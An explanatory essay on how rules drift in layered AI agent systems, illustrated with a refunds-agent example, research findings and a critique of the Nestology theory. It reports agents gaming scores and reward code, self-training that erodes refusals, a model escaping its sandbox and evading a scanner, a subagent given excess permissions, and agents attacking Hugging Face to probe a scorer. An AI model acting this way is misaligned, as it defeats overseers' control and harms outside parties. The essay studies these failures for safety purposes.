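# Rule out-of-control in nested AI systems: how a subsystem's rules drift and what a parent system can check

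## Parents, subsystems and rules that can be revised

A nested AI system is a set of AI programs in layers, in which each layer works under rules that the layer above it sets. The upper layer is the parent system, which may be a person, a program or an AI agent (a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or make payments). The lower layer is the subsystem. It may have subsystems of its own, so one agent can be both parent and subsystem. A rule is an instruction or limit that governs many later actions, whether it is written in plain language, in code or in a permission file.

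Some subsystems can revise the rules they work under. Rule drift is the growing difference between the rules a subsystem follows and the rules its parent intended. Rule out-of-control is drift that the parent did not decide on, did not understand or can no longer reverse.

Layers of this kind are common in current software. A coding agent with a large repair to make can split the job and give parts of it to subagents. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists this delegation among the normal functions of an agent's harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions and memory, carries out its commands and checks its work. The harness contains most of an agent's rules, and designers have begun to let agents rewrite it.

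### Why designers let subsystems revise their rules

Hand-written rules fit models poorly and soon become outdated. Models differ in how they call tools, follow instructions and fail, so a harness that suits one model often does worse with another. Shah and Kathrotia report that even when the model stays the same, audits of dozens of human-maintained harness releases found that manual tuning frequently stalls or breaks tasks that used to work. An agent that repairs its own rules after failures would spare engineers much of this tuning.

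Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, tested how far an agent can get with such repairs. They ran a fixed model on a set of tasks, grouped its failures by cause and had the same model propose small edits to its own harness. They kept an edit only if the pass rate rose on at least one of two sets of tasks and fell on neither. The model could learn from its failures on the first set but never saw records of its runs on the second. They tried this with three models on Terminal-Bench-2.0, a collection of command-line tasks. On the second set, MiniMax M2.5 had passed 40.5% of the tasks with its original harness and passed 61.9% with the revised one. GLM-5 improved from 42.9% to 57.1%, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the weakest of the three, went from 23.8% to 38.1%.

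Those figures are probably a little too high, since scores on the second set were also used to choose which edits to keep. They are still large, and the edits look sensible and routine: create the required output file early, stop repeating a command that keeps failing, and check dependencies in advance. Some edits went further and split the work among subagents, so an agent revising its own rules also created new subsystems.

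Revision can reach most parts of an agent. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) sorts these parts into the model itself, its context (prompts and memory), its tools, and the architecture that decides how control passes between agents. Retraining the model differs somewhat from revising the other parts, because a parent cannot read a rule from the model's weights but could in principle inspect the text and code in the other parts.

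For a change in behaviour to count as a revision, Gao and colleagues require a lasting effect on how the agent acts, as opposed to temporary obedience to an instruction. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the agent must use the retained change in later work. For example, an agent makes a revision when it writes an odd request into its standing instructions and acts on it a week later, but not when it only follows the request once.

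Designs also differ in when a revision takes effect. In the Self-Harness experiments, a fixed test outside the agent accepted or rejected each edit before it took effect. *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (2025) describes an agent with commands for adding and modifying its own instructions. These changes apply to real work immediately, and the system scores them over the sessions that follow. New tools, however, are first tested in isolation, and administrators can revert them for a time.

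Self-revision has drawbacks even when it works as intended. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found that retained experience saves an agent from repeating earlier exploration, but can also lead it to skip checks that the current task needs. Both effects occur because the agent relies on what it found last time.

### Zhao's account: fixed rules and free strategy

*Nestology* (Zhao, 2026) introduced the phrase "rule out-of-control" as part of a general theory of layered AI. In this theory, every system has five elements, S = (I, R, O, F, Str): input, rules, output, function and strategy. The function turns input into output. The rules set what the system may do, and the strategy is how it acts within them.

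Zhao's main example is a robot. People set rules for a language model, the language model sets rules for a second model that combines sensor data and plans movements, and the second model sets rules for the sensors. A sensor's rules fix its data format, measuring range and maximum rate of ten readings a second. The rate it uses within that limit is part of its strategy.

A subsystem gets its rules only from its parent, which passes down a narrower selection of its own. When strong light spoils a sensor's readings, the sensor cannot lower its own ceiling. It can only send out abnormal data, and the model above it may then cut the ceiling to eight readings a second. A subsystem can, however, freely change its strategy. Zhao uses this division between rules and strategy to argue that a system can become more capable without becoming harder to control if self-improvement changes only strategy.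 The theory also includes a formula for the meaning that rules lose between layers and a proposal for random inspections, but the argument about control rests mainly on this division.

Zhao first lists immutability among the defining properties of a rule, but in a later chapter of *Nestology* allows rules to be revised because real systems need exceptions. A subsystem that meets an exceptional case may propose a revision, the parent verifies it, and the revised rule goes to all subsystems. According to Zhao, this arrangement balances the subsystem's flexibility against the parent's control and helps to "avoid rule out-of-control". The phrase appears in this passage, but Zhao does not define it.

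On a charitable reading, the two chapters are consistent because a rule is immutable for the subsystem but not for the parent, and a proposal is not yet a rule. This makes the definition coherent but leaves a problem in the argument behind it. Zhao derives the downward flow of rules partly from the premise that a parent cannot see inside a subsystem and so cannot understand a new rule that arises there. If the premise is true, the parent is badly placed to verify a proposed revision, and if it is false, the argument for one-way rules loses one of its supports. Zhao does not say how the parent should verify proposals. An appendix lists a symbol for a pass-rate threshold, but the chapter on revisions never uses it.

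The preprint is weak evidence. Zhao, an independent researcher and its only author, posted it on 31 March 2026 without peer review and discloses that the chatbot Doubao generated text for it. It reports no new experiments. Zhao reinterprets published results on resource allocation, game-playing agents and drone swarms, and names the lack of controlled experiments as a limitation. Zhao also claims that the revision mechanism has been verified in driving, medical diagnosis and customer service, but gives no data for any of them. The preprint does offer a usable vocabulary and a clear example of how a theory that begins with fixed rules soon needs a way to change them.

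Rules and strategies are harder to tell apart in agents built on language models than in Zhao's robot. A sensor's ceiling is a number in a settings file, but an agent's memory may contain the sentence "customers who got a refund gave top ratings", which reads as a fact and can work as an instruction.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They tested seven models on 40 cases they had written from sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a memory of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models, including GPT-5, chose the kind of action that had scored well before, at the expense of the user or the business. Without the memories, none of the models did so. When the researchers told the models to treat memories as references rather than rules, the average rate of unsafe choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

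A sentence that lasts and steers many later actions is a rule, whichever file it is in. A parent system that checks only the official instructions will therefore miss some rules.

### A refunds agent and its parents

Suppose the managers of an online shop oversee a coordinating agent, which oversees a refunds agent. The managers have set three limits: a person must approve any refund above $100, refunds may total at most $2,000 a day, and each refund needs a purchase record. Within those limits, the refunds agent may revise its rules for handling refunds and has a good deal of freedom in its daily work.

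| Kind | Examples | Who may change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers' limits | $100 without a person's approval; $2,000 a day; a purchase record for each refund | The managers |
| Handling rules | Refund only customers who ask; treat one order as one refund; ask for a photo of damaged goods | The refunds agent proposes, and the coordinating agent accepts or refuses |
| Strategy | Which message to answer first; how to word a reply | The refunds agent, freely |

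Suppose the refunds agent pays back $140 without asking anyone. This is a breach, and possibly a serious one, but the rule hasn't changed. Anyone who compares the day's payments with the rules will find the breach, and the agent can go back to work under the same rule tomorrow. A revision is harder to catch because it changes the rule that the coordinating agent checks payments against, so the same comparison would show no breach.

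### Three ways in which a revision escapes the parent

The clearest failure is a rule change that the parent never decided on. The refunds agent refunds a customer who only wanted to know where a parcel was, and the customer leaves a top rating. The agent stores a note in its memory that early refunds earn good ratings, and from then on it offers money to people who have not asked for any. The coordinating agent reviews proposals to change the handling rules, but it never sees this note because the note was not submitted as a proposal. The refunds agent stays within all the managers' limits, but it can make 40 of these $50 refunds a day before it reaches the daily ceiling, and then customers with real claims have to wait.

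Shao and colleagues saw something close to this in a simulation. They ran a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to link refunds with ratings. One model in one simulated scenario, with ten queries per test, is too little evidence to estimate how common such collapses are. It does show that a single well-received mistake can cause one without an attacker.

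A parent can also approve a revision after misjudging its effect. The refunds agent proposes to issue one refund per item instead of one per order, so that refunds match the stock records. The coordinating agent checks the proposal against the managers' limits and approves it because it finds no conflict: each payment will be under $100 and have a purchase record, and the limit on the daily total will still apply. The next week a customer returns three jackets at $80 each, and the refunds agent pays out $240 in three payments without a person's approval. The wording of the $100 limit is unchanged, but the limit no longer does what the managers intended.

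Even a careful reading of the revision may not reveal this failure. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a search program called AFlow rearranged the steps by which a model writes code and kept the arrangement that scored best on programming tasks. That arrangement, which wrote three answers independently and then selected from them, looked harmless. Yet the system's refusal rate for risky code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to pick the more detailed answer, and more detail makes an answer to a request for malicious code more harmful. AFlow approved the arrangement using a test score that measured only success at programming.

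Checking that a revision runs properly does not close this gap either. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) follows agents as they rewrite their tools, strategies and memory. It keeps an update only if it passes structural and executable checks, but acknowledges that accepted revisions may still degrade performance. It also matters which tasks a rule has worked on. *RIZZ* (2026) describes a system with separate guidance for each family of tasks, because a rule that helps in one family may do harm in another. For example, a refund rule that works well for clothing could be a poor one for gift cards.

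Finally, the coordinating agent might see every revision and judge each one correctly, and the revisions together could still undo the rule. For example, the refunds agent asks to stop requiring a photo of damaged goods for claims up to $20. The coordinating agent agrees because the change saves time and the likely loss is small. Later requests raise the limit to $40, $60, $80 and $100, and each increase costs about as little as the one before. After the fifth revision, the refunds agent no longer asks for a photo in any case that it can settle without a person. The coordinating agent would have refused that change if the refunds agent had asked for it at the start.

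Some designs build up rules this way. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a playbook of procedures and tool-use rules that grows by small additions, each merged by simple fixed logic. This avoids rewriting the whole text, which tends to lose detail, but such a merge doesn't check the combined effect of the additions. Shah and Kathrotia note that instruction files that grow by one-off fixes come to contain contradictory rules.

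Memory entries that each look plausible can together cause measurable harm. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories in which the misleading entries were mostly accurate and each looked reasonable alone. Some left out a caveat, while others shifted a threshold or drew too broad a conclusion. On 108 test questions, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 88.9% of the time in the first round and 91.7% in the third. Because the researchers planted the entries and the rate was high from the start, the experiment shows how such a collection affects an agent but gives little evidence of how often agents assemble one unaided.

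In the refunds case, the coordinating agent compares each request with the current rule, and the difference is always $20. It would have to compare the latest version of the rule with the first to notice that the photo requirement is gone.

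## How a subsystem's rules drift

The coordinating agent may pass a rule down in a weaker form, so the refunds agent's rules can differ from what the managers intended before the refunds agent has revised anything. Later, the refunds agent may lose part of a rule while rewriting its instructions, or infer a new rule from its own results. A program that picks revisions by score may pick one that causes harm the score does not measure. Small changes from all these sources can also add up. All of this can happen even if nobody attacks the system and no subsystem is trying to escape control.

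### Loss in passing rules down

A parent system usually gives a subsystem a summary, plan or task note rather than its whole rulebook. Suppose the managers' rule is "Do not pay a refund above $100 until a person has approved it." The coordinating agent writes in the day's plan, "Clear the backlog by five o'clock. Refunds above $100 normally need approval." The refunds agent now has a deadline and a note that large refunds normally need approval, but it has no instruction to withhold payment until a person approves.

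In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of loss in notes between agents. They wrote office tasks in which company policy forbade one action until somebody resolved a problem. For example, an agent could not send a summary to an outside firm before a security review. One call to a language model read the full policy and identified the restriction, a second wrote a note for the next agent, and a third chose an action based on the note, without access to the policy. The first call was correct in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, so any later failure arose in the note or in the response to it.

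The researchers varied how the second call wrote the note. Some of their results were:

| Form of the note | Notes in which the restriction lost its force | Runs with a forbidden action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restriction carried over in full | 0% | 0% |
| Summary with a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Plan or deadline placed before the restriction | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated remarks that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
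| Unresolved approval left to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summary after several simulated handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Repeated summarizing damaged the most notes, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. This is plausibly because a note that defers approval gives the next agent a reason to go ahead ("approval can follow later"), while a thin summary only leaves out information.

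A note can also weaken a restriction well before anyone violates it. In a separate comparison by Sun and colleagues, with 48 runs for each kind of note, light summaries weakened the restriction in 25% of notes but led to no forbidden actions. Ordinary handoffs weakened it in every note and led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of runs. A parent that watched only the actions would have missed the weakened restrictions in the light summaries.

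The same difference between notes and actions appeared when the researchers tested two repairs. They ran 64 notes through two versions of the acting agent, which chose forbidden actions 85.2% of the time. Adding a full description of the restriction to the notes reduced forbidden actions to zero. Telling the acting agent to check for authorisation, without changing the notes, reduced them to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the notes still carried a weakened restriction that any other agent receiving them would inherit.

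Restoring the plain statement that the agent must stop helped most. In another set of runs, adding that statement alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero. Adding only the unmet condition, such as the missing approval, left them at 73.4%.

These rates are a poor guide to how often rules weaken in ordinary work. The tasks were artificial, and the researchers chose several of the note forms because they seemed likely to do damage. They also told the acting agent to treat the note as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats, which makes a weakened note more dangerous than it might be elsewhere. The experiment also tested restrictions on single tasks, which are narrower than standing rules. It does show that a later agent can mention a requirement, understand its subject and still not treat it as binding.

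### Zhao's distortion formula

*Nestology* offers a formula for how such losses grow with the number of levels. For each level k, Zhao defines three fractions: ηₖ, the share of the parent's rules that the subsystem receives; ζₖ, the share of those rules that keep their meaning; and γₖ, the share of rules about human values, such as fairness, that survive. The distortion at one level is

δₖ = 1 − ηₖ × ζₖ × γₖ

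and the total distortion over n levels is

Δₙ = δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δₙ.

Zhao concludes that Δₙ approaches 1, or complete distortion, as levels are added. The printed formula generally gives the opposite result. Suppose each level keeps 0.9 of a rule's meaning, for a distortion of 0.1 per level. The product over three levels is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, far less than the distortion at a single level, and a fourth level would make it smaller still.

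The quantity that should be multiplied is the part that survives. Three levels keep 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 of the meaning and lose 0.271. The corrected formula is therefore

Δₙ = 1 − (1 − δ₁) × (1 − δ₂) × … × (1 − δₙ).

This total does approach 1 with depth, as long as the loss at each level stays above some fixed amount.

The error is hard to spot in the main example in *Nestology*, which concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Zhao sets the three fractions at 0.18, 0.05 and 0.02, and prints a distortion of 0.991 for one level and 0.999 for five. The correct figure for one level is 1 − (0.18 × 0.05 × 0.02) = 0.99982; leaving out the third fraction gives 0.991. Nearly everything is lost at each level, so even the wrong formula gives a result close to 1 for five levels (0.99982 to the fifth power is about 0.999). Zhao also takes the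 three fractions from three different steps in the chain (the questionnaire, the choice of features and the prediction model), so their product already describes the loss across those steps, and there is no reason to apply it again at every level. Zhao says the values are illustrative, not measurements.

Even with the arithmetic corrected, the inputs are a problem. Zhao calculates η by dividing the number of rules the subsystem receives by the number the parent has. But the theory itself requires a parent to pass down a narrower selection, so a properly designed level always registers some loss. If the coordinating agent works under 40 rules and gives the refunds agent only the eight it needs, those that concern refunds, η is 0.2 and the distortion is at least 80%, even if all eight rules arrive word for word.

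A fairer measure would count only the rules that the subsystem needs and would treat stricter rules differently from looser ones. If a coordinating agent tells the refunds agent to seek approval above $80, it has changed the managers' rule, but every payment the new rule allows without approval was already allowed. Raising the figure to $120 would be a real loss of control.

It is also unclear what it means for a level to keep 0.9 of a rule's meaning. We cannot estimate that fraction from the experiment by Sun and colleagues, because the notes differed in wording and layout as well as in the number of handoffs. Their results also suggest that a single fraction describes the change poorly. Rewriting "do not pay until a person has approved" as "it is best to wait until a person has approved" keeps most of the words but turns a requirement into a recommendation.

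The corrected formula is still useful for seeing the effect of depth, but it assumes that each level works from the version it received from the level above. If every level also receives the managers' original wording directly, along with any summary from the intermediate agents, the losses no longer have to compound, though the refunds agent could still misread the original.

### Loss in rewriting

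A rule can lose its meaning even if it is never passed to another agent. An agent that adds to its instructions after each failure will eventually have a file that is too long to use well, and the obvious remedy is to have the model rewrite it. The shorter version covers the common cases but tends to drop rare exceptions, since they take up space and seldom matter. The next rewrite starts from the shorter file, so it cannot recover a dropped exception from it.

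For example, the refunds agent's file contains the rule "Treat one order as one refund, even if the customer returns the items on different days." After the rewrite, the rule is only "Treat one order as one refund." Weeks later, a customer sends back three $80 jackets from one order on three different days, and the agent treats them as three separate returns. It pays $240 without a person's approval. Nobody proposed changing the rule, and the coordinating agent would have approved the sentence that remains.

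*Agentic Context Engineering* calls the severe form of this loss "context collapse", in which a full rewrite replaces a long, detailed text with a much shorter one. The paper's playbook avoids this by using small additions, but the refunds agent lost its photo requirement through small changes, so either method can lose rules.

Handoffs between agents also require a model to compress a text, so they give some idea of which parts of a rule disappear first. Sun and colleagues checked the handoff notes for the instruction to stop, the condition that would lift it, the person who could decide, and the permitted alternative.

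| Part missing from the note | Summary after several simulated handoffs | Summary with a fixed set of fields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to stop | 86.1% | 9.7% |
| Condition for going ahead | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| Person who can decide | 88.9% | 22.2% |
| Permitted alternative | 54.2% | 2.8% |

A fixed set of fields helped a great deal, presumably because an empty field is harder to overlook than a missing sentence. Both kinds of summary kept the permitted alternative most often and the person who could decide least often. The figures for that person are the least reliable of the four, though. When five other models judged the notes, their majority verdict matched the automatic check on this point only 65% of the time.

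Learning what a rule is for may take long experience, and that knowledge is particularly hard to pass on in writing. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared agents that kept their own history with a relay of agents in which each left a note for its successor. The agents had several attempts, or lives, in which to learn how unfamiliar worlds worked. After eight generations, the relay had got about as far as an agent with its own history did in four lives. The notes lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history.

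The loss was greatest in worlds at the edge of a model's ability. It disappeared in worlds that the model could learn within two lives and in those it could not learn at all. Neither a stronger model nor instructions to the note's writer removed it. These agents were passing on their own discoveries, so the result does not apply directly to a managers' rule whose exact wording is still on file. It applies much better to handling rules that a refunds agent worked out itself, whose reasons may exist only in a history that the agent's next version will never read.

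A damaging rewrite may look like tidy editing from outside. The file gets shorter and contains fewer of the words that limit a rule ("until", "unless", "even if"). Comparing the old and new files line by line helps less than one might expect, because a full rewrite changes nearly every line, and the missing exception is hard to spot among harmless changes of wording.

### Learning from one's own record

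An agent can also acquire a rule that nobody gave it. It acts, receives a rating or a test result, and stores a lesson or retrains its model. It then applies the lesson outside the situation it came from. Shao and colleagues call harmful changes of this kind "misevolution", and looked for them in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the order of steps and the division of work). Their experiments with refunds and customer ratings dealt with memory, and their experiments on the other three parts had less obvious results.

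The table gives four of their measurements. In each row a higher figure is safer.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After a countermeasure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model, through self-training | Safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory, through stored coding strategies | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, through code taken from the internet | Refusals to adopt malicious code | Not applicable | 7.28% | 69.0% |
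| Workflow, through automatic search | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The self-training result came from Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. Shao and colleagues trained two models this way for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps on a standard set of harmful requests. The share of safe responses fell gradually during training, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Brief safety training afterwards reversed only part of the decline.

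A second method, SEAgent, trained a model to operate a computer by having it practise tasks it had recently failed. Before this training, the model refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. Afterwards, it carried out such instructions and clicked on the sites.

These two results count against the argument in *Nestology* that a subsystem stays controllable if it improves only its strategy. Self-training changed which instructions the model obeyed, even though it would seem to be the clearest case of improving only strategy, since it edits no instruction or permission file. A refunds agent could similarly stop acting on a rule against paying for suspicious claims after enough practice at closing cases quickly, while the rule itself stayed intact.

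In the memory experiment, Shao and colleagues used a coding agent that reviews its past attempts and writes down strategies. After three rounds of ordinary software repairs, they gave the model these strategies along with requests for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the model to use the strategies only for reference lowered that share to 13.1%. The researchers compared an agent that had the strategies with one that had nothing in their place, so they could not determine whether particular lessons caused the change or whether a long text about solving coding problems was enough.

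The experiment on tools used 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent might write a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive. In the second, a similar job carried a hidden danger, such as an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agent behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks, ranging from 56% to 76%. Sometimes the tool itself was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check.

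In one example, an agent wrote a program to find personal details in customer records, using a fixed list of what counted as personal, such as names and telephone numbers. It later used the program on medical records and left in ages and postcodes, which together can identify a patient. The list was a privacy rule that suited the first job, but no one reconsidered it for the second because by then it was just part of a working tool. Shao and colleagues did not compare reused tools with ones the agent wrote afresh for the second task, so it is unclear how much of the 65.5% is due to reuse.

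In the other tool experiment, the agent had to decide whether to adopt software from the internet in which the researchers had planted malicious code. The best of six models refused 7.28% of 371 samples, and 69.0% when warned to check for danger. The experiment tests vetting at one moment rather than gradual change, but it is relevant to drift because the agent would keep the software and use it again.

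Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the memory and tool experiments on newer models. They worked at the same laboratory as the first team and included some of its members, so this is a follow-up and not an independent replication. For memory they again used 40 cases, now with 11 models. Their figures give these average rates of unsafe choices:

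| Field | Without memories | With memories | With memories and a safety reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Memory has a large effect in service and medicine. The evidence from sales is weaker, because about half of the choices there were unsafe even without memories. In the 2025 experiment, no model made an unsafe choice without memories. The difference could be due to changes in the models between the two studies or to changes in how the answers were judged. Both people and a model assessed the answers in the 2025 experiment, while Liu and colleagues used only a model.

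The results also vary widely around the averages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no unsafe choice in any field, with or without memories, so the effect is not inevitable. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe choices fell from 100% to zero in sales after the reminder but stayed at 100% in service. Two models did worse in sales with the reminder than without it. Each field seems to have had about ten cases, so a difference of ten percentage points may reflect a single answer.

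Reminders also worked inconsistently for tools. With a reminder, Gemini-3-Pro's rate of adopting malicious software fell from 95% to 3%, while Kimi K2's fell only from 88% to 87%. A parent system that relies on a warning in the prompt would therefore need data on how well the warning works on the particular model.

Agents can also become safer when they rewrite their own instructions. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues let agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social forum for AI agents. The agents could edit the file that held their basic instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's revised file to four models and tested them with 30 attacks that hid instructions in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often on all four models than with the original file. For the model that had been most vulnerable, the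 success rate fell from 53% to 33%.

For two of the four models, the improvement was one attack out of 30, and all four were using the same revised file. The forum also had an unusual amount of material about security, with 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussing safety by the researchers' count. The agents seem to have picked up caution from the forum, much as the refunds agent picked up generosity from grateful customers. The change was for the better, but it was still drift because no parent system had decided on it.

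The speed of the change can also differ. Self-training eroded safe behaviour gradually, but the service agent that learned to link refunds with ratings was stable until it suddenly collapsed. A parent system that checks only for a slow decline would detect a sudden collapse too late.

### Selection on a flawed score

In the experiments on memory, the agent itself drew the wrong lesson, but a set of rules can also get worse without any agent drawing a lesson. This can happen when a program generates many versions of the rules, scores them, keeps the best and repeats the process from there. Nothing in this process stops changes that the score doesn't measure. If a harmful change also raises the score a little, the program will tend to keep it.

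Suppose the coordinating agent tries ten versions of the handling rules for a week each and keeps the one with the highest customer rating. That version accepts a customer's word that goods were damaged, without requiring a photo. All ten versions respect the managers' limits, and the rating accurately records what customers thought. But customers are pleased when they get money easily, and the rating leaves out the cost of false claims, which is recorded in a different set of accounts.

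Shao and colleagues measured this in AFlow, the search program that rearranged a coding agent's steps. The search started from a single step that wrote an answer. Over 20 rounds, the share of harmful requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The share was already high at the start, so the search alone does not explain the final figure.

The researchers then told the step that selects among answers to consider safety, and the figure fell only to 77.5%. This changed the arrangement but left in place the score that the search had used to choose it. If the search ran again on the same programming test, it would favor keeping the safety instruction only if that instruction happened to help with programming.

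Ratings from users can have the same effect as a narrow test. Liu and colleagues trained models on answers preferred by simulated users with biased views, and the models became less honest. The score measured satisfaction, and agreeing with a mistaken user is an easy way to satisfy them. Real users are more varied, so the size of the effect outside the laboratory is uncertain.

*Nestology* cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that, in a broad class of problems, it is almost impossible to design a reward without loopholes unless the reward is equivalent to the real goal. Zhao presents this as the mathematical basis for distortion that grows with depth, but the proof is about the gap between a reward and a goal, which can exist in a system with one level. The proof supports the worry about flawed scores but doesn't fix the problems with the distortion formula.

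A revision may also raise the score by changing what is counted. For example, the refunds agent scores better when fewer messages are labeled "complaint", and one of its handling rules defines a complaint. It revises the definition to include only messages in which the customer uses that word. The number of labeled complaints falls by half overnight, but customers are as unhappy as before. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone, since a search that tried many definitions would find this one because it scores well.

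Cruder versions are possible when an agent can edit the code that scores it. A coding agent that can rewrite its own program and tests can pass more tests by deleting the ones it fails. Zhao mentions a 2024 study in which Denison and colleagues saw language models learn to alter the code of their own reward function and hide the change. One of the first things a parent has to decide is therefore whether a subsystem can edit its scorer. In the complaints example, though, the agent had ordinary permission to revise a rule the scorer depended on, and it never edited the scorer itself.

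A sign of this mechanism is a score that rises while other measures of the same work stay flat or get worse. For example, the refunds agent's label count might improve while at least as many customers as before write a second time. The comparison is informative only if the second measure was not used to choose the revision.

### Accumulation

Each of these losses can be small enough for a parent to accept. Suppose the coordinating agent tests every revision of the handling rules and accepts it if the refunds agent handles at least 99% as many cases correctly as it did under the previous version. Some allowance is reasonable, because test results vary by chance. But if 50 revisions in a row pass the test and each uses up the whole allowance, the refunds agent ends with 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of its original performance. After 69 such revisions, it would have about half.

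That is the largest loss the test permits, not a forecast. Many revisions would improve the agent, and smaller losses do much less harm. If each revision lost 0.1%, 95% would remain after 50 revisions. The calculation shows a designer how much loss a harmless-looking allowance can add up to. It can also be combined with loss across levels. If three levels of delegation keep 0.729 of a rule, and 50 revisions then keep 0.605 of what remains, 0.44 of the rule is left, assuming the two kinds of loss are independent.

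Real losses build up in this way mostly when they are in the same direction. Random mistakes partly cancel out, because one revision can make the refunds agent a little too strict and the next a little too lenient. But the mechanisms in this section push the rules in a consistent direction. Each rewrite tends to drop exceptions, each round of selection on customer ratings favours generosity, and the requests about photos of damaged goods were all for fewer photos.

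The self-training experiment by Shao and colleagues is the closest of these studies to a direct observation of accumulation, because safe behaviour declined over many small updates. But no parent tested and accepted those updates one at a time. The 61% figure is therefore only a calculation, and it is unknown how close a real sequence of approved revisions would come to it.

Accumulated loss can also go unnoticed until it changes an outcome. Sun and colleagues found notes that had lost part of a restriction but still led to acceptable actions. Likewise, the refunds agent might lose its photo requirement in a month when nobody makes a false claim. The payments would look normal, and the coordinating agent might take that as evidence that the latest change was safe and approve another.

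Comparing the current rules with a fixed baseline can reveal such losses, but not every difference is drift. After 50 revisions, much of the difference may be improvements that the coordinating agent wanted and approved. A count of changed lines does not distinguish those improvements from the missing photo requirement.

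## What real incidents show, and when drift becomes dangerous

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from experiments in which researchers chose the tasks and often planted the cause of the damage. In 2026, agents also harmed people and companies that were not part of any experiment. These incidents are not necessarily rule drift, because an agent can do something forbidden while all its rules remain exactly as its parent wrote them.

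### A test for rule drift

Four questions help a reviewer tell drift from other failures.

| Question | Evidence to look for | What the answer means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did a standing rule change? | Instructions, memory, tools and permissions from before and after the incident; tests of the model if someone retrained it | If not, the incident was a breach, or a boundary never worked as the parent intended |
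| Who wrote the change? | Dated records of edits | A change by the parent is a decision, even if a bad one; a change by anyone else may be drift |
| Did the parent know? | Approvals, alerts and the parent's response to them | If the parent missed the change or misunderstood its effect, the rule was out of control |
| Did the change persist or spread? | Later sessions, and other agents that use the same file or model | If it ended with the session, it was closer to a breach |

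The refunds agent's $140 payment fails the first question because the approval rule did not change. The agent's note about early refunds and good ratings counts as drift on all four questions. The photo requirement is harder to classify. The coordinating agent saw and approved all five requests but did not detect that together they had removed the requirement, so the answer to the third question is still no. "Unknown" is also a valid answer to any of the four questions, and is common in real incidents.

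### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour in an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the instructions for the public project it was working on were to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted its results on GitHub.

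No standing rule changed. The Slack instruction remained in force, and the model breached it by following a conflicting one from a source with less authority. In another breach, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a scanner that had blocked it, openly telling the user what it was doing.

Two other findings come closer to drift. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember helped. A forgotten instruction has the same effect as a deleted one for the rest of that run, but the written rule remains for the next run. OpenAI also replayed some earlier tasks with new safeguards. In one low-severity case that the safeguards missed, the model acted as a parent by starting a second coding session, and it gave this subsystem wider permissions than the job needed. OpenAI does not report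 that these permissions carried over to later sessions.

The model's results did spread, even though OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post. Other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. A breach can therefore have lasting effects even if no rule has changed, so a reviewer who finds something spreading needs to check whether it is a rule.

OpenAI paused access to the model, added monitoring of whole runs, and later restored limited access. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after that.

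### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a detailed outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 joined the attack.

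The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit one specified flaw in a program. The instructions clearly ruled out other approaches. But the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, so many agents had impossible tasks. They looked for ways to fool the scorer instead, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's instructions did not change, so the attack was a breach. The boundary meant to separate the agents did not work as OpenAI intended.

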